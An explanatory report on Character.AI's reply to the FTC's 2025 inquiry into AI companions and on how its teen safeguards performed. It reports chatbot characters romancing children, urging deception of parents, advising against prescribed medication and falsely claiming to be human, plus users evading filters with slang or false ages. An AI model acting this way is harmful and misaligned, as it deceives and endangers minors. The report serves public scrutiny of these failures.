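# Character.AI's Response to the FTC's 2025 Inquiry into AI Companions

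## What did the FTC demand from Character.AI, and why?

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law, ordered seven companies to report on how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. The inquiry was about AI companions, chatbots that simulate human conversation and may act as a friend, confidant or fictional character. One of the companies was Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI. It responded publicly with a short statement, but it had to give the FTC a much longer answer under oath.

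People use Character.AI to chat by text or voice with AI characters, many made by other users. The creator gives each character a name, a description and sample dialogue, and a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next words) generates plausible replies in character. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on Google's conversational model LaMDA, founded the company in 2021 and opened the site to the public in September 2022, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) in the state's lawsuit against them and the company. Google rehired both men in 2024, in a deal worth $2.7 billion according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI CEO Envisions Future With ‘AI Friends’*. In August 2025 the company counted 20 million monthly users, half of them born after 1997. About 10% were under 18, eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats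 for Minors* reported that October.

### Why the FTC acted

The commissioners gave their reasons the day before the announcement, in the FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information*. They pointed to media reports that some companies had released AI companions without adequately evaluating or monitoring the risks to children. Chatbots might give children instructions for violent or illegal acts, or draw them into obscene role-play. The commissioners also worried that a child who takes a chatbot for a trusted friend may tell it sensitive information, which the company could then sell or exploit.

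Parents had already taken such complaints to court, and the best-known case was against Character.AI. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had killed himself that February. According to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*, she said he had spent months in a virtual emotional and sexual relationship with one of the service's chatbots. In Senate testimony five days after the FTC's announcement, Garcia (2025) added that the chatbot had presented itself as a psychotherapist. Two families in Texas brought a separate suit over children aged 11 and 17. According to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, they alleged that a chatbot had encouraged one of the children to harm himself and had suggested that killing his parents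 could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time.

Character Technologies asked a federal judge to dismiss Garcia's case. In May 2025 the judge dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the case proceed, including the claims of wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The suit was therefore still pending when the FTC sent its orders.

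Garcia's lawsuit ended without a verdict. A court filing of 7 January 2026 shows that she had reached an agreement with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The same defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The families in those cases had sued in Colorado, New York and Texas, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Nobody has disclosed the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

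It is less clear whether the money was paid. The Florida court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In late February, while lawyers were disputing fees, Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* still listed the settlement as pending. In October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy procedure in which a company keeps operating while it reorganises or finds a buyer. The early court papers reviewed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) left open what would happen to the lawsuits against it.

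A second death, involving another company's product, was fresher in the commissioners' minds. Adam Raine, aged 16, killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. A lawsuit filed against OpenAI in a California court on 26 August, about two weeks before the FTC's resolution, alleges that his suicidal thinking took shape in those conversations. Meador (2025) opened *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* with the case and wrote that it was not an outlier, citing reports that included a *New York Times* article on the suit against Character.AI. He also cited press investigations of sexual role-play between chatbots and underage users, and internal guidance at Meta that had permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. He wrote that chatbots are "products like any other" and that their makers must obey consumer protection law.

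His colleague Melissa Holyoak had been urging such a study in speeches since the spring. In *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) raised the concern that companies might have ignored their own staff, citing reports that employees had warned that companies were releasing the chatbots without enough protection for young users. At least one of the two articles she cited was about Meta. Neither commissioner accused Character.AI by name. Holyoak was also as firm as the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, that the FTC should leave American AI companies room to grow.

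### What a 6(b) order is

The FTC issued the orders as part of a study rather than an enforcement case, in which it investigates a particular company for breaking the law and may sue it. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency compel answers for what it calls wide-ranging studies without "a specific law enforcement purpose". The three commissioners voted unanimously to send seven orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta Platforms, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. Character Technologies was the only recipient whose main business was offering chats with characters.

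A 6(b) order is compulsory. If a company does not comply, the FTC can go to federal court, and a company that thinks the demands are excessive can petition the agency to limit or quash them, as DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025) explains. The study usually results in a staff report with recommendations for policymakers and companies, which often takes years. According to the law firm, the FTC does not use the answers themselves for law enforcement, though a study can lead it to bring cases later.

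Meador wrote that if later inquiries, "appropriately targeted", showed that a company had broken the law, the Commission "should not hesitate to act". Character.AI also faced several wrongful-death and injury suits, so it had good reason to have its lawyers check each sentence of its response before anyone swore to it.

### The terms of the order

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* contains 23 numbered demands, called specifications. They concern ownership, earnings, the products, testing before and after release, age limits, complaints, research on users and the handling of personal data. The demands cover the period from 1 January 2022 until the company has fully complied, which includes all the time since Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022. For some subjects, including age restrictions and research into harm, the FTC set no starting date.

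In its cover letter, the FTC asked each company to hold a call with staff by 25 September to discuss the timing and format of its answer (Tabor, 2025). Within 14 days of receiving the order, a company also had to identify any questions it could not answer from its own records and say who held the information. The full answer, called a special report, was due 45 days after service, which was 26 October for a company that received the order on the day of the announcement. A company official had to swear to the report, and the company had to explain any incomplete answers. The FTC warned that federal law penalizes filing a false report or failing to file one.

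The FTC encouraged companies to propose narrower searches or changes to the order's definitions, as long as the agency could still get the information it needed. An obvious candidate for Character.AI was the demand to name every character available to users, along with who created it and how the company rates its suitability for different ages. Character.AI reportedly had more than 100 million characters in August 2025, so the FTC is unlikely to have wanted to read the full list. The order is best understood as an opening demand, and the agency may have settled for much less.

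Three definitions decide how far the demands reach.

- An **AI Companion Product or Service** is a program that runs on a website, app or device, uses generative AI and "can simulate human-like communication" with the user. The FTC's examples are emotional support, social, educational or professional advice, and entertainment.
- A **Negative Impact** is "any actual or potential adverse effect" that relates, even in part, to what the chatbot produces, to how people use it (excessive use included), or to its design or software.
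- A **Mitigation Measure** is any rule, protocol, strategy or action designed to make a negative impact rarer or less severe. The FTC's examples include output filters, retraining, time limits, parental controls and automatic referrals to suicide-prevention services.

The first definition depends on what a program can do, not how the company describes it, so the order about companions covers ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. For the same reason, Character Technologies gained nothing by calling its service an entertainment platform, as it did in its marketing and later in its bankruptcy papers. The second definition covers potential harm, so a company could not leave a risk out of its report just because nobody had proved an injury. The third favors the companies in one respect, because it counts a safeguard that its makers intended to help, whether or not it did. The FTC asked separately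 for the results of any tests.

### The demands that bore most on Character.AI

The FTC wanted monthly revenue for each product, along with the sources of the money and the age groups it came from: under 13, 13 to 17, all under 18, 18 to 24, 25 or older, and any other bands the company uses for people under 25. It also asked for any link the company had drawn between its revenue and the time people spent chatting, and for its plans to make chats longer or more frequent, including what it had told investors. Character.AI had begun to show advertisements in its app in mid-2025, according to Bot Mutiny, and advertising generally brings in more money the longer people stay.

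The FTC ordered Character.AI to report its daily and monthly users and the minutes they spend, at the median, 75th and 95th percentiles. The public figures show why an average would not be enough. The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint put total chatting time at over 2 billion minutes a month, which across 20 million users comes to about 100 minutes each, or a little over three minutes a day. Garcia, also citing press reports, told the Senate that users average more than two hours a day. The first figure may cover everyone who opens the app in a month, and the second only those who chat on a given day. Neither figure measures use by the heaviest teenage users, which a 95th percentile for ages 13 to 17 would show.

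Character.AI had to list its 100 most popular characters for each year and age group, ranked separately by number of users, chat frequency and chat length. For the top 25 in each age group, the FTC also asked for the instructions and filters that shape the character's replies. Because users write the characters, an outsider could probably learn more about what 14-year-olds do on the service from these lists than from any policy document. The FTC also asked about characters that pose as licensed professionals, the kind of behaviour Garcia described to the Senate.

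In Specification 10, the FTC asked how Character.AI decided whether "to allow, disallow, or change the prevalence of" sexually themed conversations, including with minors, how it trained its products on such material, and what effect its decisions had. The FTC also required statistics by age group, and a company that had never measured how much sexual content minors saw would have had to say so under oath. The wording implies that a company chooses that amount, at least in part.

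**Age checks.** The FTC asked for every method of checking or estimating age that the company had used or considered, and why it had rejected any of them. It also asked what happens when a user's messages suggest that the user is a child. Soon afterwards, in October 2025, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that a Character.AI chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child, as Nolan reported.

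The answer on age checks also determines how far the rest of the report can be trusted, since every breakdown by age depends on knowing how old users are. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a court notice in which state attorneys general said that Americans had created more than 21.6 million Character.AI accounts by March 2025. More than 2.1 million of those accounts, or just under 10%, had a declared age under 18. In October 2025 Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, said a similar share of users reported being minors, and he expected a new age-estimation model to give a clearer idea of the real number, according to Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move*. The attorneys general argued that the company had no adequate age verification from 2022 through 2025 and had probably classified much of teenagers' data as adults'. If they are right, the figures for minors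 in Character.AI's special report would be too low for most of the period the FTC asked about, even if the people who prepared them were honest.

**Complaints and warnings from staff.** The company had to provide monthly counts of complaints, including those suggesting that a user was under 13 or that a minor had come to harm, and hand over the complaints themselves with identifying details removed. The counts also had to cover the ten most common subjects of complaint that the company did not already regard as negative impacts, which makes it harder to leave out a problem by not calling it a harm. The FTC also demanded all documents about concerns raised by employees, agents or contractors and about the company's response, a request that reflects Holyoak's worry.

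In several specifications, the FTC asked about safety measures that a company had considered or tested but not adopted, both before and after release, and the reasons. It also asked for the job title of whoever approved each version for release. The information about rejected measures may be the most sensitive part of the order for a defendant in a wrongful-death suit. A record that the company had considered a stronger safeguard and rejected it, perhaps because people would chat less, would be evidence of what it knew and when.

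### What the public may get to see

The FTC will publish confidential commercial or financial information only "on an aggregate or anonymous basis". It can disclose other material that a company marks as confidential, but must generally give ten days' notice first. A company would normally claim its revenue from teenagers and the minutes teenagers spend in chats as commercial secrets, so if the FTC publishes these figures, it will probably combine them with those of the other recipients or omit the company's name.

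Character.AI is harder to anonymize than most of the other companies in the inquiry. Readers would recognize an unnamed company with tens of millions of user-made characters, so the FTC has a reason to leave out the details most specific to the service. Even after the agency publishes its report, readers may be unable to tell which answers were Character.AI's.

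## What did Character.AI say in reply?

Within about a day of the FTC's announcement, Character.AI gave reporters a comment of roughly 90 words. In it, Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, promised to work with the agency and named three measures the company had taken to protect users. Character.AI appears to have sent the comment to newsrooms without posting it, since the exact wording is found only in news stories.

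### The statement, claim by claim

*FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem* (Ortutay, 2025), written for the Associated Press, contains the fullest version of the reply. The company said it looked forward to "collaborating with the FTC on this inquiry" and to offering insight into "the consumer AI industry and the space's rapidly evolving technology". It said it had put "a tremendous amount of resources" into safety, "especially for a startup". It cited "many substantive safety features" from the past year, including "an entirely new under-18 experience" and Parental Insights, which gives parents a summary of a teenager's activity. It also pointed to its "prominent disclaimers in every chat", which warn users that characters are not real people and that their words are fiction.

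Most outlets credited these words to the company or an unnamed spokesperson. *FTC investigating AI ‘companion’ chatbots amid growing concern about harm to kids*, Duffy's story for CNN, attributed the promise of collaboration to Ruoti. *FTC orders AI companies to hand over info about chatbots’ impact*, Feiner's story for The Verge, attributed the line about resources to Ruoti as well. The wording matches across outlets, so the company almost certainly sent them all the same text.

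News outlets carried different parts of the reply. CBS News' *FTC launches inquiry into AI chatbot companions and their effects on children* included only the promise to collaborate. Education Week's *Are Chatbots Safe for Kids?* (Prothero, 2025) paraphrased that promise and quoted the safety claims in full. It appeared on 17 September, the day after Megan Garcia told the Senate about her son's death, and the company's wording had not changed.

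Ruoti was an obvious choice of speaker but not a detached one, because Ruoti ran the work the FTC wanted to examine. Dupré reports in *Embattled Character.AI Hiring Trust and Safety Staff* that, after families filed two lawsuits over harm to minors, Ruoti had announced on LinkedIn that the company was "looking to grow" its safety operations.

**Resources.** Ruoti gave no budget or headcount for trust and safety. CNN reported that the company had about 70 employees when Karandeep Anand became chief executive in 2025. With 20 million monthly users, that is roughly 285,000 users per employee, counting all staff. The phrase "especially for a startup" measures the spending against the size of the company, but the number of people who might come to harm depends on the size of the audience, which was not small. The FTC had asked for the number and job titles of staff working on trust and safety,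 which would have shown how large the effort was.

The past year, counted back from September 2025, begins about a month before Garcia sued. By then the service had been open to the public for two years, and Ruoti did not describe what protected teenagers during those two years. The company also announced nothing new in response to the inquiry. The Jordan Times had already reported the disclaimers in December 2024, along with compulsory break notifications and a special note on characters described as therapists or doctors.

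The claim about disclaimers is the easiest for an outsider to check, because anyone can open a chat and look for them. The company probably also had a legal reason to talk about fiction. In Garcia's case, it had argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers what its chatbots produce. The judge rejected that argument at the first stage of the case, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025), a Bloomberg story. The company may want to make the argument again, which would give it a reason to keep calling its characters' words fiction.

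### What the promise to cooperate was worth

Character.AI had to answer the FTC, so its promise to collaborate is meaningful only in the several areas where the company had a choice.

Character.AI could have challenged the order, pressed for more time or asked for narrower searches. Whether asking for narrower searches amounts to obstruction depends largely on what the company wanted to leave out. The study would lose little without the full list of characters, but it would be much weaker without the record of rejected safeguards.

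Character.AI could also withhold legally privileged documents if it listed them in a log detailed enough for FTC staff to judge each claim. The company was defending several lawsuits over harm to minors, so its lawyers had probably been involved in many of its internal discussions of the subject. How broadly they claimed privilege could have affected the FTC's study more than anything Ruoti said to the press.

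The FTC (2025) also invited the company to volunteer material, writing in its cover letter that it would be "happy to consider any additional information you consider relevant". Ruoti's offer of insight into the consumer AI industry fits that invitation. It is the only part of the statement that clearly went beyond what the order required, since the FTC had asked mainly about each company's own products and records. The offer also served the company's own interests, because studies of this kind usually end in recommendations, and a company that explains its industry to the agency's staff has some chance of shaping them.

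Answering candidly also carried a risk. Insurance Journal reported that the FTC can use anything it learns to open investigations or support existing ones, a broader warning than DLA Piper had given its clients. A cautious lawyer would plan for the broader warning and volunteer little about teenagers.

Character.AI's special report and its talks with FTC staff about scope and timing are not public, so outsiders cannot see how the company made any of these choices. Its press comment is a poor substitute, because it was not made under oath and the penalties for filing a false report do not apply to it. The industry had one other chance to cooperate voluntarily that month. Prothero reported that Senator Josh Hawley said, at the hearing where Garcia testified, that the committee had invited technology companies and they had not come. Hawley did not name the companies, so his remark cannot fairly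 count against Character.AI.

### What Ruoti left out

Most of the subjects in the FTC's order do not appear in the comment at all.

- Ruoti did not mention how the company makes money from the time people spend chatting, which comes first in the FTC's own summary of what it wanted to study.
- There was nothing about what happens to the chats. Garcia told the Senate that the company collected "children's most private thoughts to further train their models" and claimed to own them. AI companies often train on conversations unless users opt out, Prothero noted, and Ruoti did not say whether Character.AI did this with minors' chats.
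- Ruoti did not explain how the company knew which users were under 18.
- The comment contained no information about complaints, either how many the company had received about minors or what it had done about them.
- Ruoti offered no evidence that any of the three measures worked.

Ruoti's omission of age checks matters most for the measures Ruoti did name, because a separate version for minors can protect only users the company recognises as minors. Seven weeks after the September comment, Character.AI announced a new age-assurance system to verify users' ages and place them in the correct age brackets (Fortune, 2025). The company was quite possibly already working on it when Ruoti commented.

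The FTC allowed 45 days for a response to its 23 demands, so a press comment could not reasonably be expected to answer them. Reporters had asked for a reaction on the day of the news, and a lawyer defending a wrongful-death suit would have removed any sentence about complaints or test results. Reporters also cut company statements, so Ruoti may have written more than they published, but a long missing passage is unlikely because the same few sentences recur consistently.

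That defence is stronger for some omissions than for others. A company would not normally be expected to disclose its revenue from teenagers in a press comment. But Character.AI chose to bring up its safety features, and it could have included a figure or two, such as the number of families using Parental Insights. The FTC asked for similar details under oath: whether each parental control was on by default, and how many users in each age group had opted in. Without such figures, the description of the safety features as "substantive" is only the company's opinion.

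### How the other companies replied

Character.AI said more than most of the recipients. News stories disagree about which companies replied because each reporter recorded only who had answered by the deadline, so the order in which the replies appeared doesn't show which company was most willing to help. Snap had not responded when CNN published its story, but the Associated Press quoted it the next morning. OpenAI gave statements to CNN, CBS News and Axios while other newsrooms were reporting that it had not replied. An early version of the Associated Press story, which Cheddar carried, quoted Character.AI before Snap had answered. Yet SiliconANGLE's *FTC questions OpenAI, Meta and others over child protections in AI companions* (2025) had comments from Snap and OpenAI by the evening of 11 September and none from Character.AI.

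OpenAI came closest to acknowledging a problem. "We recognize the FTC has open questions and concerns," its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told CNN, and she said the company would respond to them directly. She pointed to parental controls that OpenAI planned to introduce and to messages that direct users to crisis helplines. Duffy reported that after Adam Raine's parents sued in August, OpenAI had also conceded that its safeguards may be "less reliable" in long conversations. OpenAI was responding to the lawsuit, not the FTC, but Ruoti's comment contains no similar admission.

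Snap's reply was the most political. It said it shared the FTC's focus on "the thoughtful development of generative AI" and hoped to work on policy "that bolsters U.S. innovation while protecting our community". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had described the same balance when he announced the study. Snap also called its chatbot, My AI, "transparent and clear about its capabilities and limitations". That is about as hard to test as Character.AI's claim about its "tremendous amount of resources".

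Meta declined to comment on the inquiry but told CNN that it was limiting teenagers to a small group of its AI characters, such as those that help with homework. Ortutay reported that Meta also said it was blocking its chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and inappropriate romance with teenagers. Ruoti mentioned a new under-18 version without describing any limit inside it, so a parent could have learned more about the practical effect of Meta's changes than about the effect of that version.

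Alphabet and xAI did not answer the Associated Press, CBS News or CNN in time for publication, and Reuters' *FTC launches inquiry into AI chatbots of Alphabet, Meta and others* (2025) included no reply from either company. Google, Alphabet's main subsidiary, had still not answered Education Week six days after the announcement. Google was a defendant alongside Character.AI in Garcia's suit, which may have made its lawyers especially wary. A company's comments to the press, or lack of them, do not show whether it cooperated with the FTC.

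### How advocates received the inquiry

Campaigners for child safety and consumer rights welcomed the inquiry, but they commented on the industry rather than on Ruoti's text. The Tech Justice Law Project, which has brought cases for bereaved parents against Character.AI and OpenAI, called it "a welcome step". It accused companies of marketing chatbots to children "despite glaring failures to implement basic safety features" and of designing them to exploit vulnerable users by imitating human interaction. The group was arguing the same points in court, so its praise for the FTC is unsurprising. Its complaint about timing is still a fair response to Ruoti's "past year", because safeguards added in late 2024 could not have helped anyone who used the service before then.

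Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wanted Congress to act. In *FTC’s AI Chatbots Investigation Must Be Catalyst for Stronger, Enforceable Guardrails*, J.B. Branch, who works on technology companies' accountability at the group, called the inquiry "urgently needed" but warned that "voluntary promises are not enough". Branch also urged lawmakers to reject Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which Branch said would let AI companies avoid the safeguards the FTC was now examining. Character.AI presented all three measures in its comment as its own initiatives, and Ruoti did not say that any law required them.

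Common Sense Media, which assesses technology for families, had already recommended that nobody under 18 use companion chatbots, including Character.AI. When its testers posed as teenagers, companion chatbots often claimed to be real and readily supported bad decisions such as dropping out of school, Prothero reported. An improved version for minors would not meet the group's recommendation, however much the company spent on it.

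In Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025), technology policy reporter Ashley Gold called the FTC's inquiry a rare rebuke to the industry from the Trump administration. Gold wrote that it would force the companies to reveal how they thought about children's safety, but that "not much may change" unless the agency went after a particular company's conduct.

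## Did the safety measures it cited protect teenagers?

The measures protected teenagers only in part. Character.AI's filters stopped some of the worst messages, but in 2025 testers using accounts registered to children still encountered sexual role-play, dangerous advice and characters that insisted they were human. Parental Insights worked only if the teenager switched it on. Seven weeks after citing these measures in its comment on the FTC inquiry, the company announced that it would stop offering minors open-ended conversations with characters.

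### How the under-18 experience worked

Character.AI built its version for minors in stages. On 22 October 2024, the day Megan Garcia sued, it announced model changes to make minors less likely to encounter sensitive or suggestive content, according to the Kentucky Attorney General. In December it announced a separate language model for teenagers. OODA Loop's *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens* reported that this model put "more conservative" limits on characters' replies, particularly romantic ones.

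The company also uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to catch the model's sensitive replies before the user sees them. It says in its Community Guidelines, archived by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, that it uses more classifiers, and more conservative ones, for minors than for adults. Separate filters block some of what teenagers type.

Teenagers also had fewer characters to choose from. Under the December 2024 changes, the company meant to limit them to characters its trust and safety team had reviewed, and it stopped minors from publishing their own.

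Until late 2025, all of this depended on the birth date the user entered. The minimum age was 13, and the service sent anyone who registered as under 18 to the restricted model, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. A 15-year-old who entered an adult's birth year got the adult model and the full range of characters.

### What testers found on children's accounts

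The most detailed test was *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, published in September 2025 by the campaign group ParentsTogether Action. The group's adult researchers, working with the child-safety group Heat Initiative, opened accounts for five fictional children aged 12 to 15. They registered 12-year-old "Olivia" as 13, but told each chatbot character that she was 12.

For each child, the researchers picked ten characters that would appeal to someone of that age and had at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to all 50 characters for 15 minutes each, giving the child's age within the first five minutes. They then talked for 30 to 60 minutes with each of the 26 characters that had offered ideas and asked questions of their own. In about 50 hours, they logged 669 harmful replies, or roughly one every five minutes.

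| Type of harm | Replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | A teacher character, aged 34, confessed romantic feelings to a 12-year-old |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | A superhero character advised a 14-year-old on sneaking his phone into school so they could keep talking |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | A pirate character proposed staging a kidnapping to deceive a 13-year-old's parents |
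| Mental health risks | 58 | A *Star Wars* character suggested that a 13-year-old stop taking prescribed antidepressants |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | A character helped a 15-year-old plan to humiliate a transgender classmate |

The rate of one harmful interaction every five minutes probably overstates what an ordinary teenager would encounter. After a first round of 12.5 hours, the researchers spent the rest of their time, about three-quarters of the total, on the 26 most engaging characters. They raised sensitive subjects themselves in some conversations. They also defined harm broadly enough to include excessive praise and requests for more time together, which are hard to separate from the appeal of a companion chatbot. And because they tested no adult accounts, they could not show how much the teenagers' model had reduced harm.

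The individual conversations are better evidence than the total. The groups published the transcripts, and a working version for minors should not produce a romance between a 34-year-old teacher and a 12-year-old, even if the child plays along.

The filters cut off several characters that tried to start a sexual encounter, though one of them then pressed Olivia to move to a "private chat". They missed a sexual scene between another character and a 14-year-old. When the researchers posed as a 13-year-old and described self-harm, the service blocked the message and offered a helpline. They tried again with a slang term, and the character replied that it sounded nice. A filter also stopped the same "child" from repeating her age to a therapist character that had asked for it.

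The narrower choice of characters still included "Enticed Stepsister", which the researchers reached from a 14-year-old's account. The company's reviewers had either approved it or missed it. The FTC had asked about users whose messages suggest they are children. When Olivia told a character that she was 12, too young to be on the service at all, the conversation did not end.

Common Sense Media had reached a similar conclusion in April 2025, four months after the teenagers' model appeared. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), prepared with advice from psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm lab, rated the service's risk "unacceptable" but acknowledged some guardrails for teenagers. Testers easily got around those guardrails, according to the group's *AI Companions Decoded*. The group considered the guardrails especially weak in voice conversations, where teenagers could easily engage in explicit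 role-play.

Karandeep Anand, then chief executive, said in July 2025 that work to keep the service safe for young users was continuing. The statistics the FTC demanded on sexually themed conversations, broken down by age group, would best show whether that work succeeded. If such conversations fell sharply among 13- to 17-year-olds after December 2024 but not among adults, the separate model was probably the cause.

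### What Parental Insights told parents

Character.AI launched Parental Insights on 25 March 2025 as a weekly email to parents, according to Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025). The email gives a teenager's average daily time on the website and app, the characters they talk to most, and the time spent with each. It does not include the conversations, according to THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025).

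There is a reasonable case for leaving conversations out of the emails to parents, since a 16-year-old may have good reasons to keep one about sexuality private, and a parent can still notice four hours a day with a single character. But parents can learn little from a character's name about what it has been saying. The superhero who gave advice on hiding a phone was Gwen Stacy, from the Spider-Man stories, and few parents would worry on seeing her name.

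The bigger weakness is that the teenager has to switch the feature on. The company tells parents in its help pages, also archived by ConductAtlas, that their teenager can add one or more parents' email addresses in the account's preferences. The ParentsTogether Action researchers found no prompt to do this when they created their accounts. Teenagers with more to hide are probably less willing to invite a parent.

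Futurism called the feature "absurdly easy for teens to bypass" when it launched. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, a teenager could stop the reports by changing the email address on the account, or open a second account with a false birth date. The company had presented the feature as a first step and described itself as a small team that included many parents.

The FTC demanded opt-in figures by age group, which would settle much of the argument about Parental Insights. Even if 100,000 of the 2.1 million US accounts with a declared age under 18 had sent reports to a parent, that would have been less than 5%.

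Even with high take-up, the weekly summary would not warn parents about what a teenager says. The Kentucky Attorney General cites a *60 Minutes* report on Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who killed herself in November 2023. She had told the chatbots 55 times that she intended to do so, and the app never notified her parents. She died before Parental Insights existed, but its list of characters and time spent would not have alerted her parents either.

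### Disclaimers and characters that claim to be human

The company revised the disclaimer in October 2024 to remind users in every chat that the AI is not a real person, and promised a more prominent version that December. It still allowed characters called "psychologist", "therapist" or "doctor", but added a stronger warning that users should not rely on them for professional advice.

The chatbot can contradict the company's disclaimer because a language model writes its replies and stays in character. Someone playing a therapist in a story would answer "yes" if asked whether she was real, so the model is likely to answer the same way unless the company trains it not to or filters the reply.

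The company knew that some users thought a real person had started typing in place of the character. It had a help page for them, where it explained that characters are "good at pretending to be real".

ParentsTogether Action found the same problem on children's accounts. A character listed as a therapist for lesbians told a 13-year-old that it was actually a human woman named Charlotte, not a therapist. Another, an autism therapist, claimed to be a real person with years of training and an economics degree. Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician at the University of Michigan who advised the researchers, wrote that almost every companion had claimed to be real. She called this a sign of a product "programmed to mislead the consumer", whatever its label. The researchers did not count these claims separately, so her "almost every" is hard to check.

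Therapist characters have also promised users privacy. In a test by the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, one said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that state attorneys general quoted the line in a court notice. The promise was false because the company uses conversations to train its models, and a reminder that the character is not a person does not correct it.

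The Consumer Federation of America has also reported, probably from the same test, that chatbots' guardrails weakened as conversations went on. Two characters eventually supported a user's plan to taper off antidepressants and gave the user a schedule. A disclaimer stays the same throughout a conversation, so it is likely to have less effect as the user comes to trust the character.

Character.AI told *60 Minutes* that it had "always prioritized safety for all users", which did not address whether the disclaimers worked. The most useful of the test results the FTC demanded for judging that would be the share of teenagers who believed a character was human, with and without the disclaimer.

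### Kentucky's lawsuit

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its two founders in state court on 8 January 2026. According to Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026), Coleman said tens of thousands of Kentuckians used the service, including thousands under 18. The state accuses the defendants of breaking its consumer protection law by presenting the service as safe for children when they knew it was not.

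Coleman alleges in the complaint that all three measures failed. He calls the filters "reactive rather than preventive" and the parental controls largely ineffective, and he says the disclaimers are worthless when a character contradicts them. The state wants a court order to make the service safe, along with civil penalties of up to $2,000 for each willful violation of the consumer protection act.

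The public version of the complaint contains uneven evidence. It describes a "pro-anorexia" character that encouraged extreme dieting in a chat with a reporter using a 16-year-old's account. A warning appeared only afterwards and did not end the conversation. But the story came out in November 2024, before the company introduced its separate model for teenagers, so it is weak evidence against the version the company cited to reporters in 2025. The filing also describes a minor's complaint from June 2025, which could be much stronger evidence, but the details are redacted.

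Character.AI said it was reviewing the allegations. In its reply, which Legal Reader reprinted from the Kentucky Lantern, it said safety was its highest priority and it had invested significantly in its experience for users under 18. It also cited its decision to end open-ended chat for minors, which it described as "going much further than the law requires".

### The end of open-ended chat for minors

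The company had announced that decision on 29 October 2025. Users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, the company would limit them to two hours a day and gradually lower the limit to zero. It also promised an independent AI safety lab and an age-assurance system combining its own model with outside tools.

Minors could keep their accounts after Character.AI cut off their chatbot access, a change that affected some 2 million people. They could still make videos, stories and streams with characters, according to the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that they could also generate images, within safety limits, and reread their old chats.

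In the announcement, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company cited news reports and "questions from regulators" about what teenagers might see. It also cited concern about how open-ended chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly". The second concern matters because most of the under-18 experience consisted of content controls. If the conversation itself can harm a teenager, for example by encouraging dependence on a character, a better filter will not prevent that harm. The company did not say that its earlier measures had failed, and told reporters it was being more "conservative" than its competitors.

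It did not name the regulators in that passage. If the FTC served its order on 11 September, the company's full answer was due on 26 October, three days before the announcement. The FTC's questions may well have contributed to the change, since the company had to gather its records on minors to answer them. But the timing does not prove that the order caused it. Families also filed three more lawsuits against the company in mid-September, and the Texas attorney general had accused it in August of misleading children about mental health.

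### Could the company enforce the ban?

The ban made age checks far more important. Teenagers who gave an honest birth date had previously lost access to some characters and some romantic content, but now they lost the main thing the service offered, which gave them a much stronger reason to lie. Those who lied successfully also avoided the under-18 model and its stricter filters, so they could end up less protected than before the ban.

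A false birth date was therefore no longer supposed to be enough to pass as an adult. EMARKETER reported that the company would at first estimate users' ages partly from the type of character they chose to talk to. That might identify a 13-year-old who talks only to cartoon characters, but it is unlikely to distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old who likes the same anime. Stricter settings would catch more minors but also lock out more adults, who would then have to prove their age.

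Early evidence suggested that users could get around the measures. *60 Minutes* reported on 7 December 2025 that researchers could log in with a false age and click past a suicide-help message to continue chatting. The Kentucky Attorney General cites this as proof that the changes did not work. The research took place after the October announcement, but possibly before the ban took full effect on 25 November. The state also alleges that children could still reach open-ended chat in January 2026 by entering a false birth date, and that ways around the checks were widely known. It does not say how often children succeeded.

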